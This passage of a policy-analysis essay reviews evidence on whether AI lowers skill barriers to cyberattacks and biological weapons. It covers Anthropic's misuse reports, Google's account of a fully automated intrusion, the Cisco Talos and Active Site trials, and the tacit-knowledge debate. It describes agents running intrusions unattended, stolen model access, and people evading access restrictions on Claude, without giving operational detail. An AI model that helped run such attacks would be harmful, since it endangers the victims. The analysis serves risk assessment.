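A poor choice of target mattered less to the criminals, who had more trouble making money from the data once they had stolen it. The only earnings Anthropic mentions in the case are two rewards, of $2,000 and $5,000, that one operator claimed to have collected for reporting security flaws to companies the operator had also extorted. Another criminal group sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for stolen data, but Anthropic does not report that anyone paid. The theft of millions of records is therefore not evidence that the crime was profitable.

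AI also did not stop the criminals from being careless. One operator ran a large automated system for collecting passwords but exposed a server's address and the passwords to some of their own accounts. Such mistakes may not make a single intrusion much less likely to succeed, but they can force a criminal to stop operating altogether.

The claim about unsophisticated attackers is harder to assess because Anthropic says little about what they could do before they had AI. Some clearly had training. In a third case, a Chinese-speaking espionage group included two computing undergraduates, one of whom had interned at a security company and was applying for a job in offensive hacking. ShinyHunters had already carried out several large thefts.

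Much of the evidence concerns how many people an attack needs, not how skilled each person must be. Anthropic argues that even a year earlier, campaigns like these would have required many skilled operators. That could mean a novice can now run one alone, or that one skilled person can now do the work of several. For example, a lone French-speaking activist targeted 42 organisations connected with European politics, got inside at least 14, and built a search engine for the stolen personal data. This shows how much one person can do with AI, but we don't know how good a programmer the activist already was.

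A person directed every step of the operations behind several of the most serious intrusions in Anthropic's report, so less human involvement did not always mean more harm. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* says the report shows that AI has removed the skill advantage of state hackers. This may be true of many technical tasks, but AI still left some targets out of reach. One criminal group tried more than a dozen ways to access an unreleased Claude model and failed each time.

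### What other companies have found

In February 2026, Google saw attackers using AI mostly to assist human operators and had no evidence that they were widely using agents (SiliconANGLE, 2026). By May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a shift towards "industrial-scale" use.

In September, Google described a criminal who broke into an organisation's cloud systems and set up a team of AI agents there. According to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, the attacker planned, built and carried out a mass theft of login details in less than six hours. The attacker supplied a simple prompt and a set of prepared instructions. SiliconANGLE adds that the agents did the troubleshooting without an operator, a job that RAND's participants with chatbots had to do themselves.

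On 16 November, Google announced what it believes is the first cyberattack with no human involvement at any stage of the intrusion. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that the hackers' system could find software flaws, prepare attacks on them and carry out those attacks unattended. Stolen data pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education.

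The attack in this case ran without the human approvals used in the 2025 espionage campaign. Attackers can evidently skip those approvals, at least when any vulnerable website will do and a failed attempt matters little. But only the intrusion was "fully automated". People still built the system, arranged its access to AI models and had to find a use for whatever it stole. Google also found that such tools leave conspicuous traces, so they may suit criminals who want quick results better than spies who need to stay hidden for months.

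Speed also produced a lot of useless work. After an update in October fixed two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites, hundreds of supposed attack programs appeared within days. Most did not work, and Otto reports that AI had probably written them. An attacker who downloads such programs still has to find out which ones work, unless he can test each one automatically and discard the failures.

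Evidence from other companies is less direct. The Stack mentions an October 2025 OpenAI report of attackers using its models to make basic prototypes of fairly simple malware. It also describes a report by the security firm Volexity on a group with suspected links to China. Volexity inferred that the group was using AI, partly from the group's "nonsensical decisions", which suggest that nobody was checking the AI's work very closely.

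In July 2026, Microsoft published a report on an attack method used by the Russian espionage group, which independently supports Anthropic's account of the operation. Anthropic had also begun publishing technical traces for several of its cases, as critics of its 2025 report had demanded. But outsiders cannot learn from the report or the traces how the group divided the work between people and AI, because that evidence is mostly in Anthropic's own records.

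*Keep going bro, you've got this*, by the security company Cisco Talos, avoids this problem by examining records of attackers' conversations with AI models from several companies, which Talos recovered from computers the attackers had used. It concludes that an attacker's existing skill largely determines what they can achieve. Novices could produce malicious software that worked, but it did little and they struggled to improve it. Skilled attackers built far more capable systems, including one that ran intrusions unattended.

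One of its cases shows that the useful skill need not be programming. An experienced bulk email operator had AI build and run a large mailing system. The AI made many mistakes, and much of its later work went into fixing them. The operator knew too little about software to check the code, but understood email delivery well enough to often notice that the reported results were implausible and tell the AI to investigate.

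Cisco Talos found these records because attackers had carelessly left them behind, so the most disciplined groups are probably missing. Talos also judged people's skill partly by the quality of what they produced, so some relationship between skill and results was unavoidable. The conversations are better evidence of skill, because they show people asking basic questions, misunderstanding answers or catching errors.

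### Why forum users tell a different story

On the crime forums, newcomers got little from AI and experienced programmers reported modest gains. This differs from the company reports partly because most of the forum data predates the period that Anthropic's September report covers. But newcomers were still complaining in July 2026, so timing cannot be the only reason.

The companies also select remarkable cases for their reports. Anthropic warns that the ones it published in September "aren't typical misuse". Suppose 1 in 1,000 criminals who use AI achieves something extraordinary. A company with 100,000 such users could find about 100 extraordinary cases and publish the best five. A researcher who followed 3,000 users on forums would expect to find about three, and perhaps none if successful criminals kept quiet. The company could then conclude that AI had transformed crime while the researcher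 concluded that it had been a disappointment, even though both had studied the same kind of people.

Companies also see few of the failures. An attacker may give up before attracting attention, or Anthropic may ban an account without learning whether the operation continued with another company's AI. Without knowing how many people tried, nobody can calculate how often AI-assisted attackers succeed.

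Success rates vary widely in the few cases where failures were also reported. The lone activist got into a third of the 42 targets, while the 2025 espionage campaign succeeded against a handful of about 30. In one of Cisco Talos' cases, an operator with moderate skills started with a list of 9,180 potential targets and collected data from 54, or about 0.6 percent. The activist pursued particular organisations while this operator worked through a mass of unrelated ones, so the rates can't be used to rank their skill. The Talos case does show that an automated campaign can fail against more than 99 percent of its targets and still produce dozens of victims.

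Much of the disagreement disappears if AI mainly increases what people with some relevant knowledge can do. A small group can then do the work of a large one, as in Anthropic's cases, while complete beginners remain stuck, as on the forums. Cisco Talos's findings fit both observations. Forum users also spend much of their time on businesses such as spam and advertising, where faster intrusions bring little extra income.

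The sources disagree on whether a person with no relevant knowledge can now run a sophisticated attack. RAND's retest suggests that an agent needs very little help when nobody is defending the system and success is obvious. The real cases don't show whether that holds under other conditions, since most involve operators who had some experience or whose skills are unknown. So far, these cases give more support to the claim that attackers need fewer skilled people than to the claim that they need none.

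### When anyone can download the orchestration

In June 2026, Guru and colleagues expected that the software attackers build around AI models would become the main difference between dangerous users and others. By September, Anthropic had found the approach of the 2025 espionage campaign among every class of attacker it investigated. Publicly available software reproduced much of what the group behind that campaign had built for itself, and several of the newer operations used it. Otto reports that Google also found attackers using such software against an American aerospace organisation and organisations across Asia.

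A shared package can remove a skill shortage quickly, because one person solves the problem and everyone else copies the solution. Suppose an operation has four connections between stages, and an attacker gets each one to work 70 percent of the time. All four work 24 percent of the time. If a package raises each to 95 percent, all four work 81 percent of the time. If success also requires choosing a worthwhile target and making use of the results, and the attacker has a 30 percent chance of doing both, the package raises the overall chance of success from 7 to 24 percent.

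After that, orchestration would no longer be the binding constraint. Even perfect orchestration could raise the chance of success only to 30 percent, while improving the choice of target and use of the results from 30 to 40 percent would raise the chance of success to 33 percent.

Some attackers, like the early buyers of hacking tools, may be unable to set up or maintain the package. The Russian espionage group still had people revising its instructions, and the novices in Cisco Talos' cases struggled to improve what AI had built for them. Newer models may do more of this maintenance themselves. Anthropic's September cyber cases did not involve its most capable models, so they probably understate what an attacker with unrestricted access to those models could automate.

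Attackers also need access to the AI itself, which has become valuable enough to steal. The lone activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on access stolen from paying customers, and some criminals now specialise in stealing and reselling such access. Their buyers face the old problem of having to trust other criminals. Anthropic found one group that offered cheap access to Claude, secretly gave its customers a different model, and stole their login details.

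Even if packaged orchestration needs regular repair, a few maintainers could support many attackers, as server managers do for booter services. Individual attackers could then operate without knowing how to orchestrate anything.

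## What do biology trials show about people working with AI?

Attackers can download software that orchestrates a cyberattack, but in biology someone usually still has to do laboratory work by hand. In the largest trial of novices doing such work, chatbots made no significant difference to how many finished. Chatbots helped novices a great deal with biology questions answered at a computer. This difference could mean hands-on skill is the binding constraint, but some of the laboratory failures began with bad advice from the AI.

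### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised controlled trial that the research nonprofit Active Site ran in summer 2025. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. They had up to 156 hours in an equipped laboratory over eight weeks. Everyone could use the internet, and 77 randomly chosen participants could also use the leading chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

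Nobody taught the participants or gave them written methods. They had to work out what to do, pick materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and try again when something failed. There were five tasks, all using low-risk materials. Three of them, the core tasks, stood in for a longer piece of work that has both beneficial and harmful uses. The table calls these A, B and C. The figures for single tasks come from the trial team's summary, Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

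| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Core task A | 69% | 55% |
| Core task B | 16% | 18% |
| Core task C | 18% | 12% |
| Warm-up task | 82% | 78% |
| Extension task | 10% | 7% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The clearest sign of a benefit was on task A, which participants with AI also completed about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80 percent of those with AI completed task A, compared with 63 percent of those without, a significant difference. This is weaker evidence than a result for all participants because AI may have influenced who kept attending.

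Too few people finished the core tasks for the main result to show that AI was useless. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19 percent to finish without AI and 40 percent with it. With so few finishing, the trial would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of finishing.

Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have cut the success rate by about a quarter or more than doubled it, but a much larger gain is unlikely. The researchers turned to this analysis only after low completion rates had undermined the planned one, so it deserves somewhat less weight.

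Participants with AI also tended to get further before they failed, and they were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because anyone who fails an early step is missing from all the later ones, so an early lead carries forward. The result resembles that of RAND's cyber trial, in which Aguirre and colleagues found that AI mainly helped novices get started.

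Active Site explains that the chance of completing all three core tasks is the product of the chances of completing each one, as in the O-ring model. Multiplying the averages in the table would give about 2 percent with AI and 1 percent without, well below the actual rates. This is partly because participants had to complete task A before they could attempt C. Able or persistent people probably also tended to succeed at all three tasks, although nine finishers are too few to be sure. Participants who did better on a test of nonverbal reasoning were more likely to complete task A. This pattern was about as strong with AI as without, so there was no sign that chatbots made ability matter less.

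### What forecasters expected

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the result before anyone knew it. The median forecast was that 12 percent of novices would finish the core tasks without AI and 27 percent with it. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, came closest, at 8 and 16 percent. Virologists were furthest off, at 30 and 40 percent. Only 17 virologists took part, so their median is imprecise, but their long experience may have made the work look easier than it is for a beginner.

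Three months later, 65 of the forecasters learned the result and reconsidered the chance of a major human-caused disease outbreak in 2028, whether accidental or deliberate. Their median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent, and 30 of them did not change their estimates.

Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25 percent of novices finished with AI and 5 percent without. The forecasters' median estimate of outbreak risk rose to 0.7 percent, only about twice the original, even though novices in this scenario were five times as likely to finish with AI. The forecasters presumably thought that much of the risk came from accidents or trained people, or that novices who could do the laboratory work would still lack something else.

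### Bad advice or unskilled hands?

If novices failed because the chatbots' advice was wrong, newer models could raise the success rate without anyone becoming more skilful in the laboratory. Newer models would change little if the advice was good but the novices could not carry it out.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in participants' chatbot conversations and laboratory notebooks. Their reanalysis, for RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, covers task B, which begins with planning at a computer and ends with work by hand.

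Of the 77 participants with AI, 60 reached the planning step, but only 29 had a plan that could have worked, judging by their last attempt. The original trial had counted 56 as getting the step right, though many of them had made several choices, some right and some wrong, and then acted on the wrong ones. Because only 12 went on to complete the task, the higher count made hands-on work look like the main obstacle.

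Of the 60 participants, 78 percent reached the planning step, 48 percent of those got the plan right, and 41 percent of those with a right plan succeeded at the hands-on work. Planning and hands-on work were about equally weak. If all 60 had had a right plan and succeeded at the hands-on work at the same rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. If everyone who had a right plan had succeeded at the hands-on work, 29 would have completed it.

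The 41 percent may overstate novices' hands-on skill, because people who chose the right plan may also have been better in the laboratory. If none of the other 31 could have succeeded even with the right plan, the rate for all 60 would be 20 percent. Counting only the last attempt could also overstate planning errors, since someone who failed at the laboratory work with a good plan might then have switched to a bad one.

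Even so, wrong advice explains part of the failure, and novices were in a poor position to notice it. Someone who can't check a plan may work for days before learning that something is wrong, and then can't easily tell whether the plan or their own technique is at fault. Hong and colleagues found that participants with AI committed to a plan and requested their first materials for task B sooner than the others, but chose correctly about as often.

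Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered most, and that they handle poorly written questions much better than the older models did. Better models could therefore reduce the need to verify answers and to ask questions skillfully. But nobody has yet shown that novices who receive this better advice succeed more often. The forecasters expected only 7 percent of novices with AI to finish the core tasks if Active Site repeated its trial in 2026. They made that forecast before the reanalysis showed how many people had been working from a faulty plan.

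A novice can catch some errors easily. While Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues were preparing the small pilot described in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), an early version of their set-up often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. Anyone can see that this instruction is wrong, but a faulty plan can look as convincing as a good one.

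The pilot involved ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no experience of this kind of work. On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI completed a three-day task, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If AI made no difference, the AI group would still lead by at least that much about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, four of the five people with AI had succeeded, as had two or three of the others (the paper is inconsistent). Staff helped anyone who got stuck, so the pilot probably understates how hard the task would be for a novice working alone.

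### Questions answered at a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult problems from eight biology tests, with no laboratory work and up to 13 hours for the longest problems. AI raised accuracy about three and a half times, from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. (The paper reports 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds.) Novices with AI beat experts without it on three of the four tests that had expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

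AI made no clear difference on one test, for which everyone received the most important scientific paper in advance. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed most of AI's benefit, because participants no longer had to find the right source. A mistake in the instructions and some refusals by the models also affected that test. Elsewhere, refusals seem to have been a minor obstacle, since about 90 percent of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards.

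The AI often scored higher alone than novices did when using it. On one test, the best model scored 49 percent alone, while novices with AI scored 25 percent. On another, the scores were 61 and 42 percent. The comparison is a little unfair to the novices, who could not know beforehand which model would do best. Still, someone who copied a good model's answers would often have scored higher than the people who tried to improve on them.

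About 83 percent of participants with AI tried to verify what it told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Their confidence poorly predicted whether they had succeeded. Answers they were completely sure of were right only about 45 percent of the time.

Checking helps only if a person fixes more errors than they introduce. Suppose the AI is right with probability a. The person replaces a right answer with a wrong one with probability s, and a wrong answer with a right one with probability f. The final accuracy is

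a(1 − s) + (1 − a)f

This is better than the AI's own accuracy only if (1 − a)f is larger than a × s. When the AI is right half the time, the person needs to fix a larger share of the wrong answers than the share of right answers they spoil. When it is right 90 percent of the time, a person who spoils 5 percent of the right answers must fix 45 percent of the wrong ones to match the AI's accuracy.

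As the AI improves, a person who checks its answers poorly therefore does more damage, and is increasingly better off accepting them unchanged. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the AI tended to do better. If the AI became reliable enough to trust unchecked, verification could stop being the binding constraint without anyone getting better at it. That reliability would be harder to reach in a laboratory, where several answers must all be right and a wrong one can waste weeks.

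Part of the gap between the AI and its users may come from how users ask questions rather than how well they check the answers. On most of the tests, the researchers gave the models each question in a standard form, while participants had to decide what to ask. People can also get more out of a model than a single question does. On one test, novices with AI scored 28 percent and the best model alone scored 21 percent, though a few participants had found questions from that test online, which may have raised the novices' score.

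The laboratory trial is little help in judging how much asking chatbots questions matters. Neither participants who used the chatbots more nor those who sent them more pictures were significantly more likely to complete task A. But people who are struggling may ask more questions, so heavy use can be a sign of trouble as well as skill. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that people learn some laboratory skills best by watching, although researchers dispute how much of a barrier such tacit knowledge is.

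AI has improved considerably since these studies. On a test of practical virology questions, novices in Zhang and colleagues' study scored 28 percent with AI, and experts scored 22 percent without it. *Section 2*, a set of notes on Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model scored 57 percent on its own.

### What AI adds for experts

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, covers two trials in which trained biologists used AI. In one they wrote a laboratory protocol, and in the other they planned for a catastrophic scenario. Protocols written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for the older Opus 4.5 (*Section 2*). Nobody produced a complete protocol, and no plan in the other trial was both greatly improved by AI and likely to succeed.

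Opus 4.5 averaged fewer critical failures than its successor, so differences of about one failure may reflect chance or the mix of participants. The larger fall with Mythos Preview could matter a great deal, even though nobody produced a complete protocol. If critical failures occur independently and at random, about 1 protocol in 735 will have none when the average is 6.6, and about 1 in 74 when it is 4.3. Complete protocols would then be ten times as common, but a small trial would probably produce none in either case.

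These trials measure planning, and there seems to be no public trial of experts using AI in the laboratory. In a post for METR, which evaluates AI models, a researcher who co-authored the Active Site trial explains that such a trial would be much harder to run. Experts are difficult to recruit, success is harder to define for new research than for an established task, and research that could cause harm needs closer oversight. Even the trial with novices cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year.

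A trial with experts would also need a different measure of success. If 80 percent of experts can complete a task without AI, even perfect help can make success only 1.25 times as likely. Researchers would learn more by measuring how much time AI saves or whether experts can complete harder projects with it.

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace rare expert talent, which it called "the limiting factor in developing novel weapons". An outside review by MCNAIR points out that this judgement depends on evaluations that need a lot of human work. If Anthropic is right, the binding constraint depends partly on the attacker's aim, because a lack of expertise would limit someone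 inventing a weapon more than someone copying one.

Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse describes five cases in which working scientists used AI for biological research that could serve harmful as well as beneficial purposes. The scientists had got around restrictions on access to Claude, but Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm.

Claude's contribution varied widely. One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with it over several weeks about study design, data analysis and writing. Safety filters had limited this researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged the help mainly clerical. Another user had a much more capable model draft an entire grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, experimental design and statistical plan.

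These scientists mostly wanted help with thinking, computing and writing, which fits the expectation that experts lack time rather than hands-on skill. But nobody knows what they would have achieved without Claude. Anthropic could see their conversations but not their experiments, and a finished grant application is far from a successful project. The five cases are also not typical. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

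Anthropic also notes that the Soviet Biopreparat programme employed thousands of researchers, most of whom did not know that its overall goal was to make weapons. A state can therefore get expert work without finding experts who want to cause harm. This requires organisation and trust, because people must divide the work and keep its purpose secret.

### Which constraints the studies could detect

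In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) recommends judging AI safety evaluations like other experiments, by asking what they measured and which claims the results support. The table applies these questions to the search for a binding constraint.

| Study | What it could detect | What it could not detect |
|---|---|---|
| Active Site trial | Where novices fail within separate laboratory tasks | Trouble getting materials, setting up a laboratory or joining the tasks together |
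| Los Alamos pilot | The day on which novices get stuck | A modest effect of AI |
| Zhang and colleagues' tests | Weaknesses in knowledge, asking and verification | A lack of hands-on skill |
| Anthropic's planning trials | Critical errors that remain in experts' plans | Whether experts would correct those errors in the laboratory |
| Anthropic's misuse cases | The kinds of help that scientists seek | Whether that help changed the outcome |

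The trials did not test judgement, because the researchers set the aim. The Active Site trial also left out much of the orchestration, because participants did not have to turn the separate tasks into one project. Someone who could complete all three core tasks might still be unable to combine them into a project.

The laboratory trials tested chatbots, so they provide little evidence about AI connected to automated equipment. Such a system could reduce the need for hands-on skill, just as agents removed most of the typing from RAND's cyber challenges. Hong and colleagues warn against applying their estimate to AI with tools of this kind.

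A different design could separate planning from hands-on skill more clearly, even with chatbots. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend dividing a task into segments that people can attempt even if they failed the previous one. In task B, researchers could give a randomly chosen half of the novices a correct plan before the hands-on work. If that group did hardly any better than the rest, hands-on skill would be the main constraint. If twice as many succeeded, better advice alone could double the success rate.

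## Is tacit knowledge a lasting barrier to biological weapons?

A better trial would show how much hands-on skill novices need with today's AI, but not whether they will still need it in ten years. Long before chatbots existed, scholars were arguing about whether the need for such skill would last. Some hold that tacit knowledge will keep biological weapons out of most people's reach, whatever technology comes next. Others reply that the term lumps together skills that many people already have, skills that AI can teach, and skills that an attacker may not need.

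### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

*Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) traces the idea of tacit knowledge to Friedrich Hayek and Michael Polanyi. Hayek, an economist, pointed out in 1945 that buyers and sellers act on local knowledge they often can't fully put into words. Polanyi argued in 1966 that scientists depend on written methods and on practices and standards they absorb from other scientists.

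In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied how scientists learned to build a new kind of laser. The process seemed to him more like learning a language than collecting pieces of information. Collins recalls in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* that he first heard Polanyi's term "tacit knowledge" when a referee told him that was what his paper was about. He later divided tacit knowledge into three kinds, and writers on biological weapons use a similar division under other names.

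| | Collins's name | Name in biosecurity | How a newcomer gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwritten know-how | Relational | Weak | Someone explains it |
| Bodily skill | Somatic | Somatic | Practice |
| Group knowledge | Collective | Communal | Taking part in the group |

Relational knowledge may be tacit simply because an expert is keeping it secret or doesn't realise that the newcomer needs to be told. Collins thinks people could in principle make both relational and somatic (bodily) knowledge explicit, but reading an explanation would not be enough to learn a bodily skill. Even a perfect account of how cyclists balance would not teach anyone to ride.

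Collective knowledge is the kind Collins does not expect anyone to make explicit in the foreseeable future, because it depends on belonging to a society. One of his examples is a master baker. A machine can do much of the baker's work, but deciding how imperfect a loaf can be and still be acceptable depends on standards that people share.

The biosecurity term "communal" is narrower. It usually means knowledge that a particular team holds together and no member holds in full, so the knowledge tends to disappear when the team splits up. The three kinds normally occur together in real work, which is one reason people confuse them.

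*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), an early paper on chatbots, predicted that AI assistants might lower the barriers of weak and communal knowledge but leave bodily skill largely untouched. The prediction about weak knowledge is easy to believe, because an assistant can supply tips that nobody had written down in one place. The prediction about communal knowledge is less convincing. AI can combine what many disciplines have published, but it has no record of what one team learned from its own failures unless the team wrote it down.

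### Could nuclear weapons be uninvented?

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that if countries stopped designing nuclear weapons and the designers had no successors, the weapons would "in an important (though qualified) sense" have been uninvented. Textbooks would preserve the physics, but anyone who wanted a bomb would have to repeat something like the original invention.

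Mackenzie and Spinardi's newspaper article from the same year, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, gave their main evidence. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised a colleague not to join the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff, many of them to work on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

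In 1945, a spy at Los Alamos gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American bomb. Soviet designers tried to copy it and took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. Britain had scientists who had worked on the original, but its copy also took longer than the original and turned out significantly different.

These delays had causes besides missing tacit knowledge. The Soviet Union also had to produce nuclear material in a country devastated by war, as Mackenzie and Spinardi acknowledge. Both countries succeeded, so the missing knowledge delayed them by years but did not stop them.

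American weapons designers put much of what they knew into computer programs of up to a million lines, but they insisted that using the programs still required human judgement. The country had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers. This is an early example of software that contains a great deal of expert knowledge but still requires an expert to use it.

Mackenzie and Spinardi's findings do not rule out someone building a crude device fairly quickly by taking short cuts, an exception that matters for biology. Their argument is strongest for sophisticated weapons and weakens if the builder would accept a much worse one. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) gives tacit knowledge a smaller role, treating its erosion as one part of making disarmament hard to reverse, alongside changes to materials, institutions and governance.

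### The case for a lasting barrier

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons proliferation at George Mason University, has done the most to extend this argument to biology. She and a colleague interviewed scientists, technicians and managers from the former American and Soviet programmes. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2012), she concluded that gathering the necessary information and expertise did not guarantee success, an argument she developed in a 2014 book.

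Her 2026 article in a Georgetown University journal, *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, applies the argument to AI. The "de-skilling" narrative is the claim that new technology lets less and less skilled people make biological weapons. People have made this claim about one innovation after another since the 1980s, and she thinks AI is only the latest.

She starts from the claim that written instructions are incomplete. Soviet scientists designed two weapons at a Russian institute and sent extensive instructions and samples to other facilities for production. Staff at those facilities could not make the weapons until the designers came to help in person.

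Instructions also need adapting to each new place. At one of the facilities, in Kazakhstan, production took five years. The visiting designers filled the gaps in the staff's knowledge, but fitting the process to local equipment, skills and conditions took three more years of experiments. The resulting weapon differed from the original.

The next premise is that a weapon takes several stages of work, each requiring its own expertise. Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos (2014), in *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, summarise this research as showing that different teams must handle different stages and cooperate across them. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds that trouble at any one stage can endanger the whole project, and that both the American and the Soviet programmes had agents that failed at intermediate stages. This is a claim about orchestration as well as tacit knowledge.

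Secrecy makes learning harder. Most covert programmes start with little relevant expertise and organise themselves to avoid detection rather than share knowledge. In a roundtable on the book, Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016) describe covert programmes that chose people for loyalty over scientific qualifications and made research decisions out of fear.

The last premise is that a chatbot cannot pass on laboratory skill, because whatever it writes is explicit knowledge, and that a person without relevant expertise cannot tell when it is wrong. Experts can judge the advice better, but Ben Ouagrham-Gormley points out that they still have to test it in a laboratory.

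She also thinks biological weapons work depends more on knowledge than nuclear work does. In the Hear This Idea interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she explains that nuclear material is very hard to get, whereas much biological equipment is sold for ordinary uses. Analysts who look mainly at access to materials therefore conclude that biological weapons are easy to make. In her view, they overlook how unpredictable living things are and how little civilian expertise carries over to weapons.

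She describes asking a former Soviet weapons scientist whether a terrorist group could make a particular weapon. He said it would be easy. But when she asked him to go through the work stage by stage, he thought of something else the group would have to know at each stage. By the end he had changed his mind, and former American weapons scientists did the same. The virologists who overestimated novices in the forecasting study may have made a similar mistake. But someone asked to list requirements will tend to list everything his own programme needed, including things a less ambitious group could do without.

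Kathleen Vogel's book *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* examines analysts rather than weapon makers. According to Patel's write-up of a 2013 talk by Vogel, analysts concentrate on written knowledge and forget the tacit knowledge needed to use it. Carnegie Corporation of New York lists her cases, which include a Soviet weapon and the mobile laboratories that American intelligence wrongly believed Iraq had. Vogel wants assessments to consider the social and political setting in which people develop a technology.

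Marris and colleagues found the same neglect in policy writing. None of the six influential reports they name used the term "tacit knowledge". Marris and colleagues suggest that the idea is unwelcome because it undermines the promises of synthetic biology, a field that aims to make living things easier to engineer. This may explain the neglect, but it doesn't show how large a barrier tacit knowledge is. They also quote an opposing article that calls synthetic biology a "well-funded assault on the necessity of tacit knowledge". If that effort succeeds, the barrier could shrink even without AI.

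Revill and Jefferson take a position in between, arguing that communications technology has already eroded some tacit knowledge but that ignoring what remains distorts people's view of the threat.

### The case against

In the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier gives a false sense of security. They divide tacit knowledge into separate capabilities and maintain that AI can put guidance on each into words.

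Part of Brent and McKelvey's evidence is the case of a Norwegian extremist with no scientific training who taught himself, largely from online sources, to carry out technically demanding work for an attack. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* explains that he had to make choices his sources did not settle and fix unexpected problems, which he did through persistence rather than training. Brent and McKelvey also questioned three AI models from 2024 about a biological task and judged the guidance accurate.

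The extremist's case shows that one untrained person could link many stages of a project, but not how often this happens, because people who try and fail seldom leave such a full record. His project was also not biological. Brent and McKelvey consider it more complex than the biology they have in mind, but Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's point is that living things are unpredictable, which is a different difficulty from complexity.

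Their conversations with AI tested the advice, but nobody carried it out. In the later laboratory trial, chatbots made no significant difference to how many novices finished, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models often gave the novices wrong advice. This weakens both the claim that the models of 2024 were already adequate guides and the claim that the novices failed because they lacked tacit knowledge.

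The list of capabilities is also incomplete, because Brent and McKelvey look for elements of success that a language model can describe in words. A test built on the list will miss whatever words cannot convey. In O-ring production, one weak capability is enough to keep the chance of success low, so dividing tacit knowledge into parts removes the barrier only if AI can help enough with every part that matters.

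Scientists at SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that worked on the reanalysis, make a different objection. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (October 2026), by Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and four colleagues, ranks laboratory skills by how hard they are to learn. Routine execution is the easiest and consists of manual work, following a procedure in order and recognising common problems. Adapting a procedure to new conditions is harder. The hardest is expert judgement, such as working out the cause of a failure that nobody has documented.

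Jia and colleagues accept that expert judgement is a real barrier, since it takes years to develop and usually requires a mentor. But they object that critics count routine skill as part of the same barrier, although many people have it. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and about 7,500 students a year enter an international competition to engineer living things. They also argue that the simplest kinds of misuse need only basic skills, so an attacker may never need expert judgement.

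The degree figures show that ordinary people can learn routine skills, but not that they could learn as much alone, since most of those graduates had teachers, courses and equipped laboratories.

A barrier can also be worth keeping even if many people have already passed it. At the 2022 rate, ten years of graduates would come to about 1.3 million people, or 0.4 percent of the American population. If untrained people were as likely as trained people to want to cause harm, the need for training would still exclude more than 99 percent of those who wanted to. It would not stop the rest, so the article's title is half right. Inexperience is a poor strategy on its own, but losing this safeguard would matter a great deal.

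### Do failed programmes predict smaller attempts?

States wanted weapons that armed forces could store, rely on and use on a large scale. Egert notes that the United States spent almost three decades on its programme without producing a weapon that suited its military doctrine, and that the programme and the doctrine may never have matched. A state's failure to meet such requirements is weak evidence that a person without them would fail. The Soviet programme also fell short of its aims, yet Eden cites a report that the programme made hundreds of tons of one agent.

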